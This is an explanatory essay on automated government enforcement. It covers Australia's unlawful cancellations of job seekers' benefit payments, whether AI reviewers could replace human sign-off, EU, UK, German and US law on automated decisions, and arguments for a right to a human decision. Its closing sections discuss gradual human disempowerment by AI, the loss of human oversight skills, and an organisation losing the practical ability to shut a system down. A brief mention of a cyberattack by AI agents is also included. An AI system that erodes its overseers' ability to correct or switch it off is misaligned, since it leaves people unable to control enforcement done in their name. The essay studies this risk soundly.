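The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), responsible for the framework, had drafted the change itself. It believed the new wording would better reflect existing practice, so it did not change the practice or the software. Its policy staff assumed its lawyers knew how the automation worked, while the lawyers assumed the policy staff understood what the new wording would do. The lawyers told the Ombudsman that the wording had never been meant to support automated decisions.

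In April 2021, Services Australia asked what removing "must" would mean and said a meeting was "critically important". Days later, after that meeting, DEWR repeated that it expected no changes. The Ombudsman found no sign that Services Australia raised the matter again.

The later checks relied on the same assumption. DEWR tested whether the software followed its business rules, but those rules hadn't changed. Services Australia's quality-check staff looked for decisions that the law didn't support, but they believed that it supported automatic cancellation, so every cancellation would have looked normal to them.

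Outside lawyers raised the problem in September 2023 while advising DEWR on something else. The department took almost six weeks to formally request advice and didn't receive a draft until March 2024. The Secretary stopped the cancellations in July. In the Commonwealth Ombudsman's view, DEWR appeared to have passed the risk of that delay to job seekers. The outside lawyers couldn't stop the process, and the department, which could, had much less to lose from waiting than someone living on A$715 a fortnight.

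The same 2022 law required DEWR's Secretary to issue safeguards for digital services, including natural justice and freedom from bias, but set no deadline. The department consulted the public on a draft in September 2026 and is still considering the responses.

#### Making the decisions again

DEWR then had reviewing officers reconsider every cancellation. Its *Standard Operating Procedures Compensation for Detriment caused by Defective Administration* told them to ask whether an official who had used the discretion would probably have kept the payment going. They were to consider the combined effect of housing, literacy, illness, family violence, bereavement and anything else that made the requirements hard to meet, and no single factor was decisive. The guidance describes an "area of decisional freedom" in which different people can reasonably reach different conclusions from the same information.

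By 1 December 2025, DEWR had recommended compensation for 651 of the 964 people, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's follow-up report. That is about two thirds, at an average of roughly A$1,440 each. This suggests how much the missing step mattered, though the reviewers could use information that the original officers didn't have. Some relevant facts were already on record, as about a quarter of the 964 had an official marker for a problem such as mental illness, homelessness or difficulty with reading. First Nations people made up 46% of the 964 but only 16% of the people using the employment service.

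The Ombudsman also found this process unfair. In its first letter to the people affected, DEWR didn't say when or why it had cancelled their payments. People it didn't compensate at first had to send evidence about their lives going back up to three years, and anyone who had borrowed money or paid late fees had to make a separate claim. Only 54 of the people DEWR had turned down sent more information for a second review.

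The problem turned out to be larger. DEWR's *Compensation for cancellation of income support payments under the Targeted Compliance Framework* sets out a second scheme for people who lost payments for refusing or leaving a job, in cases where officials may not have used their discretion properly. It also covers people who had failed to get back in touch with their employment service and whose payments were cancelled, generally too early, because of an IT fault. A Guardian analysis cited by the Ombudsman put the number of people with illegally cancelled payments at more than 300,000. Claiming is somewhat easier under the new scheme. A written statement is usually enough to claim the missed payments, and extra losses of up to A$250 need little evidence. DEWR acknowledges in its *Principles of compensation* that it was at fault.

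DEWR's *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) explains that in December 2025 the government announced money for human decision-makers, who would consider each job seeker's circumstances before any decision to reduce or cancel a payment. In August 2026 the department's current head, Duggan, wrote in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that cancellations for persistent failures would stay paused until those safeguards were in place, probably in early 2027. Cancellations for failing to get back in touch resumed in October 2026.

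### What an AI reviewer would have caught

If DEWR had run an AI reviewer on each cancellation and given it the old rule, all 985 would have passed. In each case, the person had persistently failed to meet their obligations, the officer had found no reasonable excuse, and the rule required a penalty. DEWR's own tests would have scored the reviewer as perfectly accurate. Adding nine more reviewers with the same rule would not have changed the result.

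If DEWR had supplied the new law and asked whether each decision complied with it, the reviewer could have flagged the first cancellation in April 2022. The law said "may", so someone had to decide whether to cancel, and the file contained no sign that anyone had. Noticing this takes little legal skill, and a language model checking every file might have spared nearly all of the 964 people.

For that outcome, several other things would have had to go right. DEWR had left its staff guidance unchanged and would probably have given it to the reviewer along with the law, so the reviewer would have needed instructions to follow the law where the two conflicted. Someone would also have had to act on the warning. DEWR had dismissed the question from Services Australia in 2021, and it took almost ten months to act on the one from its lawyers. Many identical warnings might have been harder to ignore,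 or the department might have treated them as a fault in the reviewer and switched them off.

Noticing that no one has used a discretion is also much easier than using it. An AI system could help by searching the records for signs of homelessness or illness before an official decides. But many important facts weren't in the records. Between July and September 2024, 61% of Services Australia's findings that a person wasn't capable of meeting the requirements were due to information that people newly disclosed when an officer asked.

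The same finding shows that human discretion can give articulate people more exceptions. In the examples that the Commonwealth Ombudsman's staff reviewed, the outcome depended most on how well people could argue their own case and whether they were willing to tell a stranger about their lives. An AI interviewer could ask everyone the same questions, at any hour and in many languages. Some people might find it easier to tell a machine about violence at home, but others might refuse to tell it anything, so an agency would need to test how people respond before relying on it.

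An agency could go further and let the AI reviewer decide whether to make the exception, but it would have to accept that one model's tendencies might become a rule in practice. If the model consistently gave bereavement less weight than housing, it would disadvantage every grieving claimant in the country, although no parliament had voted for that. Officials differ in how they weigh such circumstances, which spreads the unfairness across claimants without removing it. DEWR's reviewers had a colleague check each recommendation, which may reduce the variation but can't eliminate it where reasonable people disagree.

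### Is there a moral right to a human decision?

Would people still have a moral claim to a human decision if AI reviewers became better than officials at finding errors and learned to weigh circumstances sensibly? In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq considered several possible grounds for such a claim and concluded that none justifies a general right.

The simplest argument for human sign-off is that people deserve the most accurate decision available, and that human judgement is more accurate than AI. But human judgement is more accurate only for some tasks. Where AI is more accurate, the principle that people deserve the most accurate decision supports using AI instead.

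Another argument for human sign-off is that people should be able to give their side and receive reasons before they lose something important, and that only a human can listen and give reasons. But an agency can collect a person's account and have a machine assess it, and many human decisions come with no hearing and no real reasons, as the Australian letters show. If the person needs a chance to speak and an explanation she can challenge, a right to those things would help her more than a right to a human.

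A related objection, that a machine treats people as examples of a pattern when the state should treat them as individuals, also applies to officials. An officer who has heard a hundred excuses about missed buses judges the next one partly by the others, and a machine may use more details about the claimant than an officer has time to read. Huq also considers the harm automated decisions may do to people other than the one judged, and again finds no basis for a general right.

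Huq suggests a different protection, a right people could enforce in court to a "well-calibrated machine decision". A system is calibrated if its estimated chances of error match how often it is wrong. If it gives each of 100 penalties a 10% chance of being wrong, about ten should turn out to be wrong.

This would work well for a photograph of a driver, where there is a correct answer. It would help less when someone asks for an exception, because where the decision-maker has discretion, there may be no correct answer to calibrate against. It would also need a safeguard against measuring the wrong thing. For example, a system that perfectly predicted whether Australian job seekers had a reasonable excuse would still have produced unlawful cancellations.

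#### A judge who could be judged

Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson defend human judgement on grounds that don't depend on accuracy in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019). They expect arguments based on machines' mistakes to lose force as the technology improves. Their alternative runs roughly as follows:

1. In a democracy, people judge one another as equals.
2. Judging someone as an equal requires that the judge could, in some meaningful sense, end up in that person's position.
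3. A machine can't be fined, imprisoned or left without an income.
4. So a machine shouldn't have the final say over such things, even if it decides as well as a person would.

Their main example is the criminal jury, whose members know they could one day be defendants themselves. That knowledge may make jurors more careful, but the argument would apply even if they were no more careful than a machine.

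The second premise is the more questionable one. A permanent civil servant with savings is unlikely ever to face a Targeted Compliance Framework penalty, so "could end up in that position" must include remote possibilities. If that is enough, perhaps it is also enough that the people who write the rules and choose the AI reviewer live under the same rules. A camera programme would easily pass that test, because ministers and officials drive too. Supporters can answer that the people who write a rule never have to look at the person it hurts, and that facing a particular person makes judging a matter between equals.

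Following this argument could also lead to more wrongful penalties. If officials would let through 20,000 a year and an AI reviewer 10,000, insisting on officials would mean 10,000 more people wrongly penalised so that a fellow citizen could judge everyone. That may be worth accepting when the penalty is prison, where there are few cases and a jury has days to listen. It is much harder to justify for a camera fine that an official looks at for twenty seconds, because an official with no time to think about the driver isn't really judging her, even if he could in principle trade places with her.

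#### Sympathy and strict rules

Eric Posner and Shivam Saran compared a language model with real judges in *Judge AI* (2025) by repeating an earlier experiment. In that experiment, Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal in an international war crimes case. The case varied slightly between judges. In some versions the defendant seemed more sympathetic, which was legally irrelevant, and in some the decision under appeal fitted better with precedent.

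The defendant's character strongly influenced the 31 judges, while precedent had no detectable effect. GPT-4o, the 2024 model that Yorke also tested, followed precedent and was unaffected by how sympathetic the defendant was. Posner and Saran tried several ways of instructing it to behave more like the judges, but none worked.

Which result is better depends on the law. In the war crimes case, the model was arguably the better judge, because sympathy should have made no difference. Someone facing a camera fine might also prefer a reviewer unaffected by how likeable she seems. But when the law requires officials to consider a person's circumstances, the facts that arouse sympathy are often legally relevant, and a reviewer that ignores them makes a legal mistake. The experiment didn't test such a law. It used only one case and one model, which is now old, and newer models may be more flexible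 or better at following an instruction to weigh hardship.

The judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy but not the defendant's character. Questioning the judges about those reasons would probably not have revealed what had influenced them. Spamann and Klöhn found out only by giving different judges different versions of the same case, which required a group of federal judges for most of an hour each. An agency could run the same test on an AI reviewer using thousands of the agency's own files.

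## Does the law accept AI review in place of a person?

An AI reviewer might be unlawful even if it did well on thousands of test files. As of December 2026, most laws on automated decisions depend on whether a person took part, so a second AI system doesn't satisfy them, however accurate it is. US constitutional law is the main exception, because courts weigh the risk of error and could prefer a good AI reviewer to a poor official. Some laws require a person to take part before a penalty takes effect, while others require this only if the affected person asks.

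### The EU's general rule

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs most decisions that agencies and companies in the EU make with personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. A fine or a stopped benefit has legal effects. A ban from Instagram may qualify too, especially for someone who earns a living on the platform. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, treats Article 22 as a prohibition, so it applies even if nobody objects.

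The prohibition does not apply if full automation is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented to it, or if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards. In the first two cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. An agency that fines drivers can hardly rely on their consent, so in practice it needs a statute that authorises the automation.

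Adding an AI reviewer doesn't take a decision outside Article 22, because two automated systems are still automated processing. A parliament might pass the necessary statute if the AI reviewer worked well, but without that statute the agency would still be breaking the law.

A human glance may not be enough either. An introductory passage in the GDPR describes automated decisions as made "without any human intervention", which could suggest that a single click takes a decision outside the rule. But LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report from London's public-sector innovation office, cites guidelines from EU regulators that require a meaningful human role, not just a token one.

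#### A score that decides

In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied information and the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when agreeing or refusing a contract. Otherwise SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain the score to the applicant, and the lender couldn't explain it.

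The ruling is a problem for bulk approval. If an official approves a batch of penalties because an AI reviewer passed them, a court could treat the AI reviewer's verdict as the real decision, even though a person signed. This is an inference, since SCHUFA and the lender were separate companies and the case concerned a contract. But the court considered what determined the outcome, and an official who spends six seconds on each case has little to rely on except the AI reviewer.

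#### Two employees at Uber

Uber closed several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. It said that its software only flagged suspicious activity, and that two employees on a specialist team had to agree before it closed an account. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected it in April 2023 because Uber had not shown that the employees' role was much more than symbolic. The account closures therefore counted as automated decisions, and the drivers were entitled to learn how Uber had reached them.

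On paper, Uber's procedure was stronger than most sign-offs, since it required two people to agree. But the company lacked evidence that those people had made a real assessment, and replacing one of them with an AI reviewer would not have helped. An agency that wants to rely on human review in court needs records of what its reviewers examined and how often they disagreed with the software. Courts in other countries don't have to follow the Amsterdam ruling, but they apply the same article. According to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), Uber was also fined €825 million over automated decisions under Article 22.

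#### Has the Digital Omnibus changed Article 22?

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data law. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. The member states' governments, which negotiate in the Council, seem to have shared some of that concern. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed a Council text that appeared to drop the change. The Council of the EU confirmed in an April note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), that the next draft kept the prohibition.

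The April draft would still have relaxed the contract exception by letting a company call an automated decision "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. That would help a platform defend an automated ban, but would do little for an agency that issues fines, because a fine doesn't arise from a contract.

EU governments agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The European Parliament expects to settle its own in February, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). The two sides can negotiate a final text only after that.

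Police forces follow a separate directive when they process data to investigate or punish crimes. It similarly prohibits fully automated decisions that harm someone, unless a law authorises them and gives the person at least a right to human intervention.

### Banned users and suspended couriers

EU law treats an Instagram user and a food courier very differently when a platform closes their accounts.

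The Digital Services Act lets a platform ban the user automatically, though Article 22 of the GDPR may still apply. If she complains, Article 20(6) of the Act requires qualified staff to supervise the decision on her complaint, which cannot be solely automated. The platform would be in breach if one AI system banned her and another rejected her complaint without human supervision, even if a third system reviewed the rejection.

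The word "supervision" is open to interpretation, however. Staff could supervise by reading every complaint or by overseeing software that drafts thousands of answers. The ban on solely automated decisions suggests that someone has to contribute to each answer, but the article doesn't specify how much. A platform might argue that having a person approve answers in batches is enough, but the Amsterdam court's approach to Uber suggests that this argument would fail unless the platform could show that the person sometimes changed the result.

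The courier has a stronger right. Under the Platform Work Directive, which the EU adopted in October 2024, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract. This covers self-employed couriers as well as employees. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect, and the courier can then ask for a review. An AI reviewer can advise the person making this decision but can't replace them.

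Each member state has to write these rules into its own law. According to DLA Piper's *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*, the Czech legislation prohibits automated termination and requires platforms to appoint someone with authority to override automated decisions. Platforms must answer requests for review within two weeks.

All member states had until 2 December 2026 to implement the directive, according to Ius Laboris' *EU Platform Work Directive* (2026), and some were far behind earlier in the year. Germany was still drafting its law in May, according to DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)* (2026). Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) notes that a German law on undeclared work also affects delivery platforms but does not implement the directive. A directive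 generally can't be enforced directly against a private company, so where national law is missing, a suspended courier has to rely on Article 22 and arguments like those in the Uber case.

The EU's AI Act will go further for AI systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. Once the Act's duties for high-risk systems take effect, organisations using these systems generally may not act on a match until at least two people have separately confirmed it. Where EU or national lawmakers consider this requirement disproportionate, they can exempt police and border authorities.

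### The UK: permission with safeguards

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but a replacement for Article 22 took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system that relies on safeguards.

Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". An organisation may make such a decision, even one with legal effects, if it gives the person affected information about the decision and lets them respond, contest it and obtain human intervention. If the decision uses sensitive data, such as information about health, ethnicity or religion, the organisation also needs either explicit consent, or both a substantial public interest and a contract or legal authority.

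Suppose HMRC had replaced its temporary staff with an AI reviewer that approved or blocked each Child Benefit suspension. Data protection law would probably have allowed this, because travel and payroll records aren't normally sensitive data in this sense. But with no official involved, HMRC would have had to explain each suspension to the parent and involve a person if the parent asked. A law that treats a computer's decision as an official's would not have removed these duties, because it gives the decision legal authority without involving a person in it.

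#### What counts as meaningful

The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, sets out its test for human involvement in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). A person should review every decision before it is applied, consider the relevant data, understand the system's limits, and have the authority to change the result. Designing the system beforehand doesn't count, and neither does checking a few cases, because the unchecked cases have had no human involvement.

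Under review by exception, cases therefore fall into two legal groups. In the earlier example, only the 68,500 penalties that the AI reviewer escalated could have meaningful human involvement. For the other 931,500, the agency would have to provide the safeguards for automated decisions, even if it also ran an excellent random audit.

The draft also leaves a possible loophole. Under the draft, a system doesn't make a decision when it merely applies a simple rule that a person has already set, such as a shop's list of accepted payment cards. A platform could argue that its strike threshold is such a rule, and that the person who set it made the decision. But someone, or something, still has to judge whether each post deserved a strike. The draft lists fines and other penalties as decisions with legal effects, which also suggests that the ICO would interpret the exception narrowly.

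The ICO distinguishes involvement before a decision from intervention afterwards. Its *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) describes intervention as a qualified person reconsidering the case at the affected person's request, looking at the original data and any new evidence. The organisation normally has a month to respond. That is a long wait for a family without Child Benefit, so a check before the suspension is worth more to them than a correct answer a month later.

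None of this guidance is final. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says it will inform a statutory code, and the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described it as forthcoming on 13 November. The ICO's draft impact assessment, published in May, cites evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Ministers can declare, with Parliament's approval, that certain kinds of case do or don't have meaningful human involvement. A future government could therefore make the test stricter, or accept a form of review that the ICO would consider token.

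The Act has different rules for police and intelligence services. Police may withhold the usual safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable with meaningful human involvement. The person therefore gets a human review without having to ask for one. The test for human involvement is much weaker for intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if no human had an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them, so a decision would apparently not count as entirely automated if an official had that opportunity and never used it.

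### Germany: no discretion, no official

Under section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, an authority may issue a decision entirely by automatic means if a legal provision allows it and the authority has neither discretion over the outcome nor a margin of assessment. An authority has a margin of assessment when courts largely leave it to decide how a standard applies, such as whether a candidate is suitable for a civil service post.

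If Australia had had the German rule, fully automated cancellations would have become unlawful once Parliament changed "must" to "may" in its benefit law. Adding an AI reviewer would not have made them lawful, even if it weighed homelessness and bereavement better than most officials, because the rule protects discretion by reserving it for people, regardless of how accurate the AI is.

The weakness of section 35a is that it applies only to fully automated decisions. It does not apply if software prepares a cancellation and an official approves it, and it contains no test of how much the official must do. Rulings under the GDPR, such as the one on SCHUFA, have to fill that gap.

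Under separate provisions in tax and social security law, authorities may fully automate a decision unless they have reason to have an official handle the individual case. An AI reviewer could therefore lawfully look for the facts that call for an official. Tax offices also pick some returns at random for an official to examine. The authority must also take account of relevant facts that the person reports and the automatic process would have missed, such as a claimant's note about the journey home across a land border.

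Traffic fines come under yet another statute, which leaves it to the authority's discretion whether to pursue an offence at all.

### The United States: weighing the risk of error

The US has no general equivalent of Article 22, but its Constitution prohibits the government from taking someone's life, liberty or property without due process of law. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court set out how to decide what process is due.

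George Eldridge had lost his disability benefits after officials reviewed a questionnaire and his medical reports. He argued that he should have had a hearing before the payments stopped. The court disagreed, because he could have a full hearing afterwards and the decision rested largely on doctors' reports, which it thought fairly reliable. It weighed three things:

1. what the person stands to lose,
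2. the risk of a mistaken decision under the current procedure, and how much another safeguard would probably reduce it,
3. the government's interest, including the cost of that safeguard.

This list does not require the safeguard to be a person. The court also looked at how a procedure performs across cases in general, an approach that suits statistical evidence about an AI reviewer. But the court was cautious about statistical evidence. Reversal rates in the case ranged from 3.3% to 58.6%, depending on which decisions the parties counted.

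The earlier example shows how the test might work. An AI reviewer that blocks everything it flags lets through 10,000 of the 50,000 wrongful penalties. Officials who spend ten minutes on each case and catch 90% of the errors let through 5,000, but need about 167,000 hours. That is about 33 hours for each additional person spared a wrongful penalty, or roughly $1,700 at $50 an hour. A court could reasonably find that too much for a $200 camera fine, but the same calculation favours using officials when a family could lose $6,000 in benefits.

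If the officials are so rushed that they catch only half the errors, they let 25,000 wrongful penalties through, and the AI reviewer is both cheaper and more accurate. A claimant could even use the same test to argue that the agency must add an AI reviewer, because it would prevent many errors at little cost.

The argument has limits. Due process normally includes notice and a real chance to respond, and an AI reviewer provides neither by checking a file. In 2019, a federal appeals court let a due process claim go ahead from the Michigan workers, who complained largely that they had lost money without a proper warning or hearing. A second system that checked each fraud finding might have spared many of them, but those it missed would have had the same complaint. The Supreme Court has also long required an impartial decision-maker in benefit hearings, and it has not decided whether software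 can be one. The test does not apply to private platforms, since it binds only the government.

#### Federal agencies and health insurers

Federal agencies also have to follow White House policy on using AI. In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget issued Memorandum M-25-21, which defines AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. Agencies must test such systems before use, monitor them, and ensure suitable human oversight. People harmed by a decision should, where appropriate, get timely human review and a chance to appeal. An AI reviewer could help with the testing and monitoring, but it doesn't replace the human review. The memorandum doesn't require a person to sign each decision, and agencies can waive its requirements in some cases. It also doesn't bind state agencies like Michigan's, but the US Department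 of Labor had already told Michigan that a computer may not make a finding of unemployment fraud alone.

Some of the clearest American rules concern health insurance. As in AI enforcement, software recommends a decision and a professional is supposed to check it, although refusing to pay for treatment isn't a penalty. Since January 2025, California has prohibited insurers from letting AI deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may make that decision. An Arizona law that took effect in 2026 requires an insurer's medical director to review each such denial individually, use independent medical judgement, and not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. A doctor who simply accepts an AI reviewer's verdict doesn't meet that requirement, even if several AI systems agreed on it.

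Federal rules for private Medicare plans also require a physician or other suitable professional to review a medical refusal before the plan issues it. Humana sells such plans, and the plaintiffs suing it allege that it disciplines staff who depart from the nH Predict algorithm. If they are right, requiring a professional's review did not ensure that the professional was free to disagree. Arizona addresses this more directly by requiring independent judgement, although a regulator would still need evidence of how the doctors work.

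### Before, afterwards or not at all

The rules fall into three groups according to when they require a person, and a single law can appear in more than one.

| When a person is required | Main examples | What an AI reviewer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | Platform workers' accounts in the EU; German decisions involving discretion; medical refusals in California and Arizona; decisions under GDPR Article 22 where no exception applies | It can advise, but a person must still decide |
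| Afterwards, if the person asks or complains | Most solely automated decisions in the UK; GDPR decisions based on contract or consent; complaints under the Digital Services Act | It can make the first decision more accurate, but can't replace the later human review |
| No general requirement | US constitutional due process; the first decision to ban a user under the Digital Services Act | It may replace a person, and under US law its accuracy can count in its favour |

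A right to have a person review a penalty afterwards may reach few of the people who need it. If people used it as rarely as people in Michigan appealed, about 7% of the time, an official would see only 700 of the 10,000 wrongful penalties that passed the AI reviewer. The other 9,300 people would lose their money despite having the right to a review.

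## Would people still be in charge if AI checked AI?

A right to human review doesn't help people who never use it. Similarly, a minister may be legally entitled to switch off an enforcement system but have no staff who could do its work and no way to learn that it has gone wrong. She then has formal authority (the legal right to decide) without effective authority (the practical ability to change what happens).

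Some AI researchers fear that people could lose effective authority over whole societies through many small handovers to AI that each look sensible. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that this could happen even if no AI system tries to seize power, and that it could end in human extinction. Enforcement raises the much smaller question of whether an agency, a court or a parliament could still correct the penalties that software imposes in its name.

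### From dependence to disempowerment

The argument covers economies and cultures as well as states. The part about states runs roughly as follows:

1. States have always depended on people to work, pay taxes, serve as soldiers and staff the offices that apply the law.
2. This dependence makes states responsive. A government that treats people badly enough loses their cooperation, and its soldiers, police and officials can refuse orders.
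3. AI can take over much of this work, which weakens the dependence.
4. A state that needs people less has less reason to serve them.
5. Elections, ministers and oversight boards can all survive while AI systems make more and more of the decisions that matter.

The best evidence for the second premise concerns money. Kulveit and colleagues cite research that links public education and wider political rights to the state's need for skilled workers and willing soldiers. They also point out that states funded by oil revenue instead of taxes can give their citizens less attention. They say much less about officials who refuse orders, and name no historical cases.

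Kulveit and colleagues write that officials use their discretion to apply the law less strictly than it is written, and that governments may like AI systems partly because, unlike officials, they don't challenge authority out of personal conviction. They also expect that any review of AI decisions "may depend on yet more AI-driven cognition", as it would if AI reviewed enforcement decisions.

Their argument has to be extended to conclude that replacing human sign-off on fines or benefit decisions would itself weaken human control. A state that automated its camera fines would still depend on taxpayers and voters. The extension is more plausible if the police, the tax office, the benefits agency and the border service all do the same. It fits private platforms less well, because Instagram's users, for example, never had much power over its moderators.

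Each handover can also be hard to resist. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that companies that would rather keep their employees may have to replace them to compete with more automated rivals, and that preserving human participation may therefore require law. Budget pressure can have a similar effect on a benefits agency, even though it has no rivals. If one agency uses a hundred people to check a million penalties and another uses seven, the finance ministry will ask the first to explain the difference.

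### Would officials forget how to check?

Officials who stop checking cases may lose the ability to check them. *Hybrid AI for Explainable and Accurate Conversational Agents in eGovernment* (2026) raises this concern about caseworkers who rely on an AI assistant, but only as something "we can imagine". Some of the best measurements of this loss of skill come from medicine.

During a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera, and software can mark possible polyps, growths that sometimes turn into cancer. A Polish study looked at examinations that doctors did without AI. They found precancerous growths in 28.4% of these examinations before the software came into routine use and in 22.4% afterwards. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, treats the drop as an early signal, because the study compared two periods without random assignment and something else may have changed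 between them.

A more recent Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used the software. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before using the software, 26.7% while using it and 27.2% afterwards. Less experienced doctors did better with the software, and afterwards were about as good as at the start, once the researchers allowed for differences between patients.

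The trial was small enough that the experienced doctors' true rate could have fallen to about 23%. Each doctor also used the software for only about 70 to 310 examinations, while an official might go years without checking a case. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) even reports that trainees who learned with such software did better later, though the study included only six doctors.

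All these doctors kept examining patients themselves, but officials would stop examining cases if AI review fully replaced human sign-off. The closest parallel is an IT services firm that had automated its fixed-asset accounting, which records the value of its clients' equipment and other long-term property. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) examines what happened when managers withdrew the software. According to Digital Nation's *AI and skillsets*, the accountants could not do the work without it, which caused major problems for clients.

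Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain how this can happen in a later paper on cognitive automation, *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023). As people rely more on the software, they pay less attention to what it is doing, to maintaining their own skills and to checking its output. Neither the workers nor their managers may notice the loss. The evidence comes from a single firm, but it is more comparable to enforcement than colonoscopy is.

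In *Technology-induced erosion of skills*, Penttinen accepts that people have to let go of obsolete skills to benefit from automation, but sees a problem when workers remain accountable for tasks they no longer understand and can't step in when the automation fails. The officer who is legally responsible for a benefits computer could end up in that position. The risk is lower for a camera programme, because a new reviewer can probably learn to recognise a phone in a photograph within days, while learning when to distrust a wage record takes longer.

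### What would leaders know?

Officials who handle cases also notice when something looks odd and tell their superiors. Michigan's director switched off the automatic fraud findings after her staff told her there were too many of them. In Australia, staff at Services Australia asked what removing the word "must" from the law would mean. Nobody had designed these warnings as a safeguard.

If AI handles and reviews every case, leaders may depend on AI to learn how enforcement is going. This is a problem even if the AI reviewer deceives no one. A reviewer that can't recognise averaged wages as a fault will report a low error rate, and a minister who reads the report will have no reason to ask questions.

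There is little direct evidence on how much leaders would miss, but outside investigators have had a related difficulty. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines a cyberattack by AI agents that OpenAI was testing. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had more than a thousand very long transcripts to read and had to leave much of the analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents".

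Human bureaucracies don't reliably report bad news either. Michigan's managers ignored a lawyer's advice against the fraud rules, and the automatic findings ran for 22 months before staff warnings had any effect. In Australia, the department answered the question about "must" by repeating that nothing would change.

### Could the agency go back?

In the earlier example of a million penalties, AI review reduced the number of human reviewers from about 100 to seven. Suppose the agency then discovers a serious fault in the AI reviewer and switches it off. At ten minutes per case, the seven people can review about 69,000 cases a year, or 7% of the total. For the other 93%, the agency has to drop the penalties, issue them unchecked, or turn the faulty AI back on.

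*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes in general terms how an organisation can keep the legal authority and physical means to shut a system down, but find it increasingly hard to do so because it has no workable alternative.

Australia's experience suggests that going back to human decisions is slow. The employment department expects its pause in cancellations for persistent failures to last about two and a half years, though it also had to sort out the law and compensate people. In Michigan, trained staff went back to making all fraud findings after 2015.

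In both agencies' cases, many people still knew how to do the work. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) considers a more distant future in which rebuilding human expertise costs so much more than using AI that no institution acting rationally would pay for it. In its simulations, human capacity falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years with common safeguards. These figures follow from the model's assumptions, so they illustrate the worry but are not a forecast.

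### An order that nobody can refuse

In August 1938, Switzerland closed its border to Jewish refugees from Austria. Paul Grüninger, the police commander in the canton of St. Gallen, kept letting them in and backdated their papers so that they seemed to have arrived before the closure. He saved hundreds of people, perhaps thousands. The canton dismissed him in 1939, and a court convicted him. Another court cleared him in 1995, 23 years after his death.

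Grüninger could do this because the order had to pass through him. An automated check of his entry dates against railway or hotel records would probably have exposed him much sooner.

Refusing an order can also alert the public to it. In October 1973, President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead, and his deputy also refused. The next official in line carried out the order, but the refusals caused such an outcry that a new prosecutor took over within two weeks.

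Such cases are famous because they are unusual, so they can't show how often officials refuse unjust orders or how often refusing helps. Most officials in most unjust systems have done as they were told. Officials have also used their power to obstruct just laws. For decades, registrars in the American South turned away Black citizens who were entitled to vote, and an incorruptible machine would have registered them.

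An agency could instruct an AI reviewer to block unlawful penalties, and the AI might do so more consistently than officials who fear for their jobs. But whoever controls the reviewer can change that instruction for every case at once, perhaps without anyone outside noticing. With 100 human reviewers, a government that wants to punish its critics has to persuade, frighten or replace most of them, and any of them can talk to a journalist. With seven reviewers, the government has fewer people to win over, and they see only the cases that the AI sends them. If AI replaces all the human reviewers, the government may need the cooperation of only the engineer who maintains the instructions.

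The protection that human sign-off provides depends on officials having time to see what they are approving. An official who spends six seconds on each penalty is unlikely to notice that the list contains unusually many opposition politicians.

### Who would lose power?

Losing officials who can refuse orders makes leaders stronger because they meet less resistance, but lost skills, filtered information and dependence on the system make them weaker. A government could have great power to punish people while understanding little about whom it is punishing or why.

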